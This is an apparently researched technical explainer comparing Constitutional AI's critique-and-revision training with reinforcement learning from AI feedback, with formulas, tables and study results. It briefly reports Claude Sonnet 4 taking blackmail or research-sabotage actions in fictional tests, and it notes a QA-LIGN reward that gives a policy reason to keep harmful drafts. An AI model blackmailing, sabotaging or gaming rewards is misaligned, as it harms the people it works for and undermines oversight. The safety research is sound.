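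The revised answer replaces the first one, so the procedure can run again with a newly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each prompt and kept all four revisions. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added examples of both to the prompt.

They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on these revisions at half its pretraining learning rate, and mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep it helpful. (The paper's introduction mentions only the final revisions, but its description of the method includes those from every round.)

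In an example from the paper's appendix, nearly all the improvement came in the first of the four rounds, and the last round arguably made the answer worse. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model suggests going at a busy time and taking small items. In the first round the model criticises this advice, and its revision argues against theft and mentions food banks. In the second it identifies no faults and barely changes the answer. In the third it writes that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. In the fourth it writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned children, and it removes the point that theft is against the law.

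### How the revisions scored

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with 52-billion-parameter reward models trained on human choices. The average harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the average helpfulness score fell. Helpfulness could fall even if the revisions were well written, because the prompts asked for harmful things and an answer that withholds them is less helpful to the person asking. The fall still shows why the ordinary answers in the training set matter.

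The steady rise in harmlessness scores may overstate the value of later revisions. The researchers read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later ones helped only sometimes. They also warn that reward-model scores become less reliable at high values, where later revisions tend to fall.

Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score. One likely reason is that many of the 16 principles are very similar. Bai and colleagues still favoured a larger set because they expected it to produce more varied revisions, which would help later reinforcement learning. They didn't study this quantitatively.

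Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Smaller models' revisions generally scored higher when a critique came first. For larger models, the critique made almost no difference, though revisions that followed one always scored slightly higher. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, as in the shoplifting example, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. A large model may mostly need the instruction to remove harmful content, whether or not its critique is sound. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a critique has little effect on the revision, it is weak evidence of why the model changed its answer.

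Crowdworkers judged SL-CAI more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was less helpful than the helpful-only model that generated its training data, but revising the answers made it more harmless. It was still more harmful than RL-CAI and than an RLHF model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Why a rewrite might teach more than a score

A rewrite gives the policy a better answer to learn from, while a policy trained on scores has to find one by sampling. SFT uses this information imperfectly. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that matching a target token by token is only a proxy for the quality of the whole answer. The loss penalises a low probability on an unimportant word as heavily as the same low probability on the word that makes the answer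 safe.

A rewrite should help most when the policy would almost never produce the desired behaviour by itself. Suppose that the policy declines the wifi request with probability $q$ and otherwise complies, and let $z$ be the log-odds of declining. Fine-tuning on a refusal raises $\log q$. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for declining and 0 for complying raises the expected reward, which is $q$ itself. The two gradients are

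$$\frac{d \log q}{dz} = 1 - q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dq}{dz} = q(1-q).$$

If the policy declines once in a thousand attempts, the first gradient is a thousand times larger than the second. With GRPO, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain a refusal. In every other group, all the answers would get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. A judge that gives finer scores can ease this problem, but only if some answers are slightly better than the rest.

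SFT is also simpler to run, because it needs no judge and no sampling from the policy during training. Bai and colleagues note that developers can therefore run the supervised stage without an efficient reinforcement learning system, including developers who want to train harmful models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used SFT for most of the safety experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) because it let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. They report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

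Another advantage is that developers can read the answers before training on them. A developer who read the shoplifting example could discard the fourth revision. But with about 731,000 revisions, nobody would read more than a sample. Developers can also read a policy's answers during reinforcement learning, but by then the policy has begun to learn from them.

### From human comments to written principles

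Researchers trained models on revised answers before Constitutional AI, using critiques written by people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) observed that a choice between two answers conveys little information. They instead wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and had OpenAI's InstructGPT model write up to 20 revisions of each summary based on its comment. For each summary, they used a text-embedding model to select the revision closest in meaning to the comment, then fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on the selected revisions. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time.

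They also ran a control that Bai and colleagues don't report, a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Evaluators preferred the model trained on revisions to this one 57% of the time. With only 100 posts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the revisions themselves helped.

Bai and colleagues replaced the human comments with a model's critiques, guided by principles they chose ad hoc. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, kept the critiques and revisions but derived the principles from what people had written. They used annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another and responses to a survey about how AI should behave in general. A language model turned these texts into short principles and merged similar ones, and the researchers kept ten. For comparison, they produced another ten with Inverse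 Constitutional AI, an existing method that infers principles from people's choices without their reasons.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B separately on each list of principles. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rewrites. They then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model, on nearly 4,000 pairs that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled using the same principles.

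Of 51 people surveyed, 41 personally preferred the list based on reasons and values, and 10 preferred the other. The two trained models scored almost equally on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%), and on BBQ, a test of social bias. But across 100 hostile prompts, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the reasons-and-values list and 37% of the answers from the other model.

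The content of the principles can therefore matter a lot, even though Bai and colleagues saw no benefit from having more of them. The Inverse Constitutional AI list was almost entirely about clear and detailed writing, with nothing on harm. The gap appeared even though the revision prompt for both lists included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. But the principles also guided the DPO stage, so the revisions may account for only part of the gap. Both models were trained on revisions, so we can't tell from this study how much revision itself helped.

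### When a model revises better than it answers

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's first answers are good. Revision repairs a share $r$ of the bad answers and spoils a share $h$ of the good ones. The share of good answers then changes by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,h,$$

which is positive only if $p < r/(r+h)$. If revision repairs half of the bad answers and spoils a fifth of the good ones, it helps only when fewer than about 71% of the first answers are good.

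By this measure, Constitutional AI had nearly ideal conditions. Its prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, and the model answering them had not been trained to avoid harm, so there were few good answers for revision to spoil.

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) repeated the four rounds of critique and revision on newer models, but did no training. They used 1,000 adversarial prompts and had GPT-5 judge the answers. They also tried a single round in which the model was given articles of the French penal code relevant to the request.

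| Model | Harmful first answers | After four rounds with Bai and colleagues' principles | After one round with relevant laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

One relevant set of rules apparently works better than four principles drawn at random. But some of the difference may come from the single round's stricter instructions, which ruled out harmful content even in fiction.

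Revision can help even when the model sees the principles before it first answers, which is a harder test. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer with the whole constitution in the prompt, rate their own answers against each principle, and revise if any rating was too low. The principles were deliberately unusual, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West. Under one constitution, revision cut the rate of violations from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 4.0% to 2.9% for Mistral-7B. The researchers argue that models are better at noticing violations than at avoiding them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, by several of the same researchers, presents this only as a hypothesis.

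*Reflect* also includes a case with little to repair. GPT-4.1-mini's first answers violated a constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness only 0.27% of the time. A more intensive revision procedure, which had reduced violations from 7.7% to 1.4% under the unusual principles, raised them to 0.53% here. The numbers are so small that the increase could be chance, but the formula does predict a loss when nearly every first answer is good.

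Revision can do much more damage on questions with a right answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked how 29 open models changed their answers without new information. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 25.5 percentage points, but it also made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong. Training on every revision would teach the model those new mistakes along with the corrections.

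Outside help makes a large difference to revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes revision by a model alone from revision guided by outside sources, such as search results or a person's comments. Success with such guidance doesn't show that a model can find its mistakes without it.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 34 models revised their answers with and without feedback, on 1,000 problems including maths, law and essay questions. Each answer was graded against a checklist of about ten items. When the models had to find the faults themselves, most barely improved over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the models were told which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. That score is less impressive because the feedback came from the same checklist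 as the grades. But it suggests that the strongest models of 2025 could fix most faults once they knew about them, and that their main difficulty was finding them.

A constitution helps a model less than that feedback does, because it describes kinds of faults without showing whether a given answer has them. A constitution still seems to be enough for catching obvious harm, such as advice on shoplifting, but probably not for catching a subtle error in a legal argument, where finding the mistake takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it.

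The model must also be able to make the change. Scheurer and colleagues asked different sizes of GPT-3 to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a model with about 6.7 billion. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) also found that only the largest models could use such feedback. Smaller models have since become much better at it. In *Statutory AI*, Mistral 7B made most of its harmful answers safe. But smaller models still lag on harder problems. In *RefineBench*, Llama-3.1-8B gained only 28.7 points when told what to fix.

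### Whether revision adds anything to a good prompt

Even where revision works, a simpler method might produce equally good training data. A developer could put the constitution in the prompt, collect the model's first answers, and train on those answers with the constitution removed from the prompt.

The fine-tuning results in *Reflect* make this a serious objection. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers and tested it with no principles in its prompt. The model's average rating for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 on a scale of 1 to 5. But with the principles in its prompt, the original model had averaged 4.55 on its first answers, and revision raised this only to 4.65. Training on the first answers might therefore have worked almost as well, but *Reflect* didn't test this.

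Kutasov and colleagues tested what rewriting adds and found a very large effect. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, in fictional scenarios. It took such actions 22% of the time. They built a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude first answered under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow its constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote its answer.

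Training on the rewritten answers reduced the rate of harmful actions to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so training on the prompted first answers achieved very little. The training conversations were also quite unlike the tests, in which Claude itself faced the dilemma.

Prompting alone was much more effective on another of their datasets, which closely resembled the test scenarios. Training on answers that a judge had checked for good behaviour lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When they also used a carefully chosen system prompt to generate the answers, the rate fell to about 3% without any rewriting. Rewriting is worth the extra step when even a well-prompted first answer leaves a lot to improve.

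## The case for using both, revisions first

Bai and colleagues used revise-then-train to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then made the model's good behaviour more reliable. They never proposed revise-then-train as a complete method. Later projects have kept the two stages in that order but changed what happens in each, and a few tested the model after each stage. Those tests are the best available evidence on whether developers can skip a stage.

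### Why revisions might come first

Fine-tuning on revisions can make a rare behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Bai and colleagues expected this to shorten the reinforcement learning stage and reduce the exploration it involves.

In the earlier example of a policy that declines the wifi request once in a thousand attempts, GRPO could learn from fewer than 1% of its groups of eight answers. More generally, if the policy declines with probability $q$, the share of groups that contain both refusals and compliant answers is

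$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8.$$

If fine-tuning on revisions raises $q$ from 0.001 to 0.3, this share rises from 0.8% to 94%. But if the warm-up goes too far and raises $q$ to 0.999, the share falls back to 0.8%, and reinforcement learning can improve the policy further only if the judge distinguishes between better and worse refusals. This is one reason to want varied revisions, as Bai and colleagues did.

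"Revisions first" is a slightly misleading description of Constitutional AI. In the published method, the model that wrote the revisions had already been trained for helpfulness with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). However, any model that follows instructions well could write the revisions.

### How RL-CAI is made

In the second stage, SL-CAI first writes two answers to each harmful prompt from the first stage. A feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, then receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage and drew one at random for each pair. Under one principle, the feedback model should choose the answer that is less harmful and that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. The feedback model's prompt also contains a few worked examples.

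As in direct RLAIF, the feedback model doesn't have to write anything. Bai and colleagues take the probabilities it gives to the two labels and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose answer A to the wifi question explains why breaking in is wrong, and answer B does the same but adds a hint about weak passwords. If the feedback model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.54 and "(B)" a probability of 0.06, its preference for A becomes 0.9.

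That number is a soft label. A hard label would round it up to 1, and the reward model would learn something different from it. With $p$ as the label for A and $\Delta$ as the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = p \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big) + (1-p)\log\big(1 + e^{\Delta}\big),$$

which is smallest when

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

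With a label of 0.9, the loss is therefore lowest when the two scores differ by about 2.2. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the reward model learns to treat close calls like obvious ones. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

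Bai and colleagues also tried having a model reason step by step before choosing. This made the larger models considerably more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. But the model usually ended its reasoning by naming the answer it judged better, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, this caps the target gap at about 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 99%. Without the limit, the trained policy gave more extreme answers. Reasoning before choosing has since become the more common way to produce such labels, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

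The reward model learns from these AI labels for harmlessness and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then starts from SL-CAI. Bai and colleagues thought it would help to generate the response pairs with this same model, because the reward model would then have been trained on answers like the policy's, at least early in training. They suggested updating the reward model with new AI feedback as the policy's answers changed.

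### What reinforcement learning added to the revisions

Crowdworkers found RL-CAI significantly more harmless than SL-CAI, and also more harmless than the two models trained with human feedback. SL-CAI was less helpful than both human-feedback models. These rankings come from 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, across 24 model versions. Bai and colleagues plot the Elo scores without printing the values, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

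A second measure supports the result on harmlessness. In earlier red-teaming work, people had tried to get harmful content out of a model and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict this rating and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. RL-CAI's predicted harmfulness fell during reinforcement learning, which started from SL-CAI. The 0-to-4 rating concerns only whether the attack worked, whereas crowdworkers in the main comparison had been told to prefer explanations to evasive answers. However, raters may differ in how they use the scale, and the prompts were hand-picked.

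RL-CAI was trained with both revisions and reinforcement learning, so its results don't show that reinforcement learning beats revisions. It also trained on about 1.28 million prompts, four times as many as SL-CAI. Its reward model used human labels for helpfulness, so its advantage in helpfulness can't be credited to AI feedback. The harmlessness labels all came from AI, which makes the gain in harmlessness better evidence for AI feedback, but the extra prompts could still explain part of it. A fairer control would have fine-tuned SL-CAI further on revisions for the additional prompts, but Bai and colleagues don't report one. They report that too much reinforcement learning made RL-CAI overly harsh and prone to boilerplate.

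The human-feedback models are an unplanned test of skipping the revisions. Both went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage. The one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness ended up more helpful and more harmless than SL-CAI. Reinforcement learning without a supervised stage could therefore beat revisions alone, at least when people supplied the labels and the policy saw four times as many prompts.

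Bai and colleagues had also removed a supervised step, context distillation, from their earlier RLHF recipe. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. They saw little benefit from it because reinforcement learning improved the model so much more. This weakens the argument that a supervised stage is necessary, although context distillation is not the same as training on revisions. The evidence lacks a run that uses AI feedback on harm without SL-CAI.

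### Training a model to revise as it answers

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* measures the two stages separately, but trains a different skill from SL-CAI, which learns only from rewritten answers. A Reflect-Reasoning model learns to write a draft, assess it against the principles in its prompt, criticise it if necessary and produce a revision, all in one output. The principles change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to learn to apply a constitution it hasn't seen before.

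For the supervised stage, the untrained model drafted answers under 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125. GPT-4.1 then critiqued and revised the drafts it judged to need work. The researchers removed some of the unrevised examples so that two-thirds of the data contained a revision. They fine-tuned the model on the whole sequence, including the draft.

In the GRPO stage, the policy makes four attempts at each prompt, and a judge makes two comparisons for each attempt. One sets the policy's draft against an answer from the untrained model, and the other sets the revision against the draft. For attempts of up to 512 tokens, the reward is

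$$R = 0.2\,(f + b + v + w + k).$$

Here $f$ is a score of up to 1 for following the format. A draft that beats the untrained model's answer gives $b = 1$, a tie gives 0 and a loss gives −1. The revision's score, $v$, works in the same way, except that a loss normally gives only −0.3. Winning both comparisons makes $w = 2$, and $k$ runs from 1 for the best of the four final answers to −1 for the worst. Longer attempts get a small penalty.

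An attempt in the correct format receives a reward of 0.6 if its draft ties with the untrained model's answer, its revision improves on the draft, and its final answer ranks first. If the draft beats the untrained model's answer instead of tying with it, the reward is 1.2. If drafts weren't compared with the untrained model's answer, the policy could earn rewards by writing poor drafts that are easy to improve.

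The stage-by-stage results are for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model's answers with the untrained version's on principles held out of training, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training | Win rate over the untrained model with the principles in its prompt | Win rate over the untrained model prompted to critique and revise |
|---|---|---|
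| SFT only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the untrained model as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO with a stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

In the first comparison, the share that the trained model did not win roughly halves with each row, from 21.8% to 10.8% to 5.3%. The middle row is the most informative because its judge was the model that training started from, so the gain from 78.2% to 89.2% can't have come from a stronger judge. However, GPT-4.1 still supplied the critiques and revisions for the supervised stage.

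Claude, the automatic judge, favored the method somewhat more than human annotators did. It preferred the Reflect-Reasoning answer in 91.3% of comparisons, while the majority of annotators preferred it in 85.3%. The Tulu model's final answers after full training were 63.5% longer on average than those of the untrained model prompted to revise, but length doesn't seem to explain its result. In the 62 cases where both models revised and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter, the trained model still won 75.8% of the time.

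The researchers also replicated Constitutional AI on Olmo-3-7B, another open model, and compared the replica with Reflect-Reasoning trained from the same starting point. Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons when both models had the principles in their prompts, and 76.8% when the replica didn't.

According to its listed settings, their replica used one round of revision instead of the original's four, then DPO instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) also substitutes DPO in its replication on Llama 3-8B. A recent "Constitutional AI" result may therefore come from training that included both stages but no reinforcement learning with a reward model.

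The 77.1% win rate is not a result for direct RLAIF either. Both models had trained on revisions, and the rewards in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* came mainly from comparisons and rankings, whereas direct RLAIF scores each answer separately. Reflect-Reasoning could also think longer before answering. On the held-out principles, it wrote an average of 1,104 tokens per prompt, compared with 179 for the replica, and its final answers alone averaged 381. The models also had to follow unfamiliar principles, which Reflect-Reasoning trains for. On financial questions, with the principles in both models' prompts, its win rate fell to 59.0%.

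### Revisions followed by a judge's checklist

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) come closer to combining revise-then-train with direct RLAIF in *QA-LIGN*. They fine-tuned a policy on examples of revision, then rewarded it using a judge's assessments rather than a trained reward model. The policy was a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned to comply with harmful requests. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, because models with extensive safety training often refuse to assess harmful text.

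Language models first expanded three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions about an answer, grouped into 40 dimensions. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no gates, such as whether the answer avoids hate speech. If an answer fails a gate, that whole dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension takes the lowest grade among its remaining questions. Averaging the dimensions gives one score per principle, and the answer's overall score is

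$$r = \min\Big(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\Big).$$

An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.6 for harmlessness receives −0.6 rather than the average of 0.4. A plain average would have rewarded harmful advice for being accurate and useful.

The supervised stage used only 500 examples, each with a draft, a reflection based on the checklist, and a revision. GRPO then ran for 100 updates on 1,600 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on six safety tests.

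| Test | Starting model | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2% | 80.6% | 34.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 81.3% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| ALERT | 40.9% | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 85.0% | 67.3% | 13.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 78.3% | 75.3% | 26.9% |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6% | 72.3% | 30.5% |

SFT alone made the model slightly safer on four tests and less safe on two. It also raised the failure rate on six of seven sets of attacks from another benchmark, HarmBench. Dineen and colleagues say that the model was still largely unsafe after SFT but had learned the format of draft, reflection and revision. Their scoring may also make SFT look worse than it was. For the full method, they counted any answer without a revision as harmful. If they did the same for the SFT model, some of its failures may have been formatting errors rather than harmful content.

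There is a problem in how the reward treats drafts. Let $R_1$ be the score of the draft and $R_2$ the score of the revision. When the revision is better, the total reward is

$$R_1 + R_2 + 10\,(R_2 - R_1) = 11R_2 - 9R_1,$$

so a better draft lowers it. A draft that scores −0.5 and a revision that scores 0.5 earn 10 together, whereas a perfect draft followed by an equally good revision earns only 2. Dineen and colleagues did find harmful content persisting in the drafts after training. They expected longer training to remove it, but the formula gives the policy a reason to keep it. The draft comparison in Reflect-Reasoning guards against this.

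*QA-LIGN* includes a baseline that trains the same starting model with DPO and no revisions. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from Meta's safety-trained Llama and the rejected one from the uncensored version. The baseline's average failure rate on the six tests was 34.9% after 100 steps and 18.4% after 800, compared with 18.7% for the full *QA-LIGN* method. Revisions therefore weren't needed to reach that level of safety, at least when a safety-trained model's answers were available. The 800-step baseline did refuse more harmless requests (6.5%, compared with 0.67% for the full method), but that test had only 200 prompts.

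### Teaching the rules before rewarding their use

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, developed in 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, uses a different kind of data in the supervised stage. OpenAI gave a model the safety specification relevant to each request, had it reason about the specification and answer, and filtered the responses with a reward model that could also see the specification. It then removed the specification from the prompt and trained on both the reasoning and the answer.

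The same reward model provided the reward signal for reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that the supervised stage provides a "strong prior" for safe reasoning and that reinforcement learning then makes this reasoning more effective. It regards this as an advantage over Constitutional AI, where the principles shape the training data but are never shown to the model being trained. SL-CAI has to infer from the rewritten wifi answer that privacy and the law were the reasons to decline, and the reasons won't be as clear in most answers in its training set.

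The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. But the two models differed in much more than safety training, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. The order is still in use. The pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for instance, trains OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b first on documents about a constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally with 60 steps of GRPO, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

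### Skipping a stage

Neither Reflect-Reasoning nor *QA-LIGN* includes a run with reinforcement learning alone. Such a run would be awkward to set up because both rewards are designed for a model that already writes a draft and a revision in a fixed format. The supervised stages partly serve to teach this format, so it's unclear how much a policy that answers directly, as in ordinary direct RLAIF, would need such a stage.

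*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tests each training stage without the other, on a task far from constitutional training. Its model learns to ask questions that expose hidden disagreements between collaborators. The baseline scored 28.0% on F1, which combines precision (few false alarms) and recall (few misses). Reinforcement learning alone barely improved on that, because the policy rarely received a useful signal. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 38.1% at best, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 51.8%.

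The supervised checkpoint that led to this result scored only 26.6%, slightly below the baseline, because it had learned to ask sensible questions but missed most of the disagreements. Reinforcement learning kept the precision and improved the recall. The SFT model in *QA-LIGN* also performed poorly but was a useful starting point. A supervised model's own score can therefore be a bad guide to how much it helps the next stage. SL-CAI performed worse than RL-CAI, but we can't tell from that how much RL-CAI benefited from starting with it.

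Work on AI agents also supports using both stages. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), a model repairs its own failed attempts at a task, and a verifier scores the repairs before they enter training. The researchers conclude from their ablations that both the supervised warm-up and reinforcement learning are necessary. Removing the verifier's scores made the repairs worse, and the researchers warn against trusting a model's own repairs as training targets. Bai and colleagues did not filter their revisions this way.

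But reinforcement learning often works without fine-tuning on revisions first. In the maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GRPO on a base model produced larger gains than fine-tuning on rewrites. Lee and colleagues used direct RLAIF to improve helpful dialogue without first fine-tuning for the task. In both cases, the policy could already produce good answers some of the time. The need for revisions probably depends on how rare the desired behaviour is. An instruction-tuned model from 2026 that already declines most harmful requests needs little help from revisions to learn to do so, while a model that must follow an unusual constitution may rarely produce answers worth rewarding.

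The evidence against skipping reinforcement learning is more consistent. Reinforcement learning improved on the supervised model in Constitutional AI, Reflect-Reasoning, *QA-LIGN* and *Illusion of Alignment*. These gains may only mean that the supervised stages were too small or too poor. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* makes a similar point, based on the finding that SFT on a stronger teacher's answers could beat the full pipeline. It suggests that the benefit may come from better data and not from reinforcement learning. This could well be true of *QA-LIGN*, with its 500 examples. It fits Reflect-Reasoning less well, since that model had already learned from GPT-4.1's revisions and still improved when its own untrained version was the judge.

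More SFT may also have drawbacks. *Beyond SFT* reports that fine-tuning reasoning models on safety examples improved their safety inconsistently and damaged their reasoning.

Nobody in these studies tried reinforcement learning before revisions. The results support adding reinforcement learning after revisions, but they don't show that revisions would be less useful if they came second. Fine-tuning on old revisions might cause a problem, because it would pull the improved policy back towards the answers of whichever model wrote them. That risk would be much smaller if the improved policy revised its own latest answers.

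## Does the kind of feedback matter, or the way it is trained on?

Direct RLAIF and revise-then-train differ in both the kind of feedback and how the policy is trained on it. In direct RLAIF, the feedback is a judgement, and the policy learns from the contrast between better and worse answers. Revise-then-train instead trains the policy to imitate a revised answer, which is itself the feedback. Either difference could explain a gap between the trained models.

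A developer can also pair feedback and training methods differently, by fine-tuning on whichever answer a judge picked or by training a model to prefer a revision to the original. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried all four combinations on the same prompts in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Whether revisions or judgements worked better depended on the training objective.

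### Learning from pairs of answers

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better ($y_w$) and the other worse ($y_l$). A judge can make a pair by choosing between two of the policy's answers. A reviser can make one by rewriting an answer, with the rewrite as $y_w$ and the original as $y_l$. In the wifi example, the answer recommending a hacking app would be $y_l$, but SL-CAI's training discards it.

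DPO, the most common way to train on such pairs, tracks how much training has changed the probability of each answer:

$$u(y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ is a constant, often between 0.03 and 0.1. The value of $u$ is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. With $u_w$ as the value for the better answer and $u_l$ as the value for the worse one, the loss for a pair is

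$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-(u_w - u_l)}\big).$$

This is the loss that trains a reward model, with the policy's change in log-probability in place of the reward model's score. The SFT loss contains only $y_w$, so it can't use the information that another answer was worse.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between $u_w$ and $u_l$. If training moves $u_w$ to 1 and $u_l$ to −1, the difference is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. If training instead moves them to −1 and −3, the loss is the same, although the better answer has become less likely than it was at the start.

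D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-zero (anchored preference optimisation) to prevent this. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = \sigma(u_l) - \sigma(u_w),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This rewards raising the better answer and lowering the worse one separately. In the example, the loss is −0.46 in the first case and −0.22 in the second, so the policy has a reason to prefer the first.

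Raising the probability of the better answer in a pair is a mistake if the policy can already write a better one. For example, a policy that usually writes answers scoring 9 out of 10 gets worse if it learns to write the preferred answer from a pair scoring 8 and 6. For such pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer another loss, APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers that of the worse answer more.

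### The same prompts, judged or revised

The policy in their experiment was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo was both judge and reviser. They drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the judged pairs, Llama wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4-turbo picked the clearer, more correct and more engaging one. For the revision pairs, Llama wrote one answer, and GPT-4-turbo improved it by the same three criteria while copying everything that needed no correction. In one case, Llama wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected this to three and kept the answer's outline.

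The researchers threw out revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 revision pairs. They also built a control dataset in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer without seeing Llama's.

They trained Llama on each dataset for 18 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 40.5% on the August 2024 version. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over the 18 checkpoints. KTO-pair is a related loss that measures each answer's change against the policy's overall drift.

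| Objective | Judged pairs | Revision pairs | GPT-4-turbo's own answers over Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the better answer | 2.55 | 0.92 | 2.73 |
| DPO | 2.71 | 2.77 | −4.40 |
| KTO-pair | 1.13 | 2.92 | 0.50 |
| APO-zero | 2.19 | 4.39 | −12.02 |
| APO-down | 3.06 | −3.61 | 0.16 |

With SFT, judged answers did better than revisions. With DPO the two were level, and with APO-zero revisions gained twice as much as judged answers. Switching from SFT to APO-zero raised the gain for revisions by 3.47 points and lowered it for judged answers by 0.36. The table therefore contradicts any general claim that revisions are better feedback than judgements, or that contrast is better than imitation.

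SFT on revisions, the combination closest to Constitutional AI's supervised stage, was one of the weakest. It produced a smaller gain than SFT on Llama's own selected answers, even though the revisions contained the work of a much stronger model.

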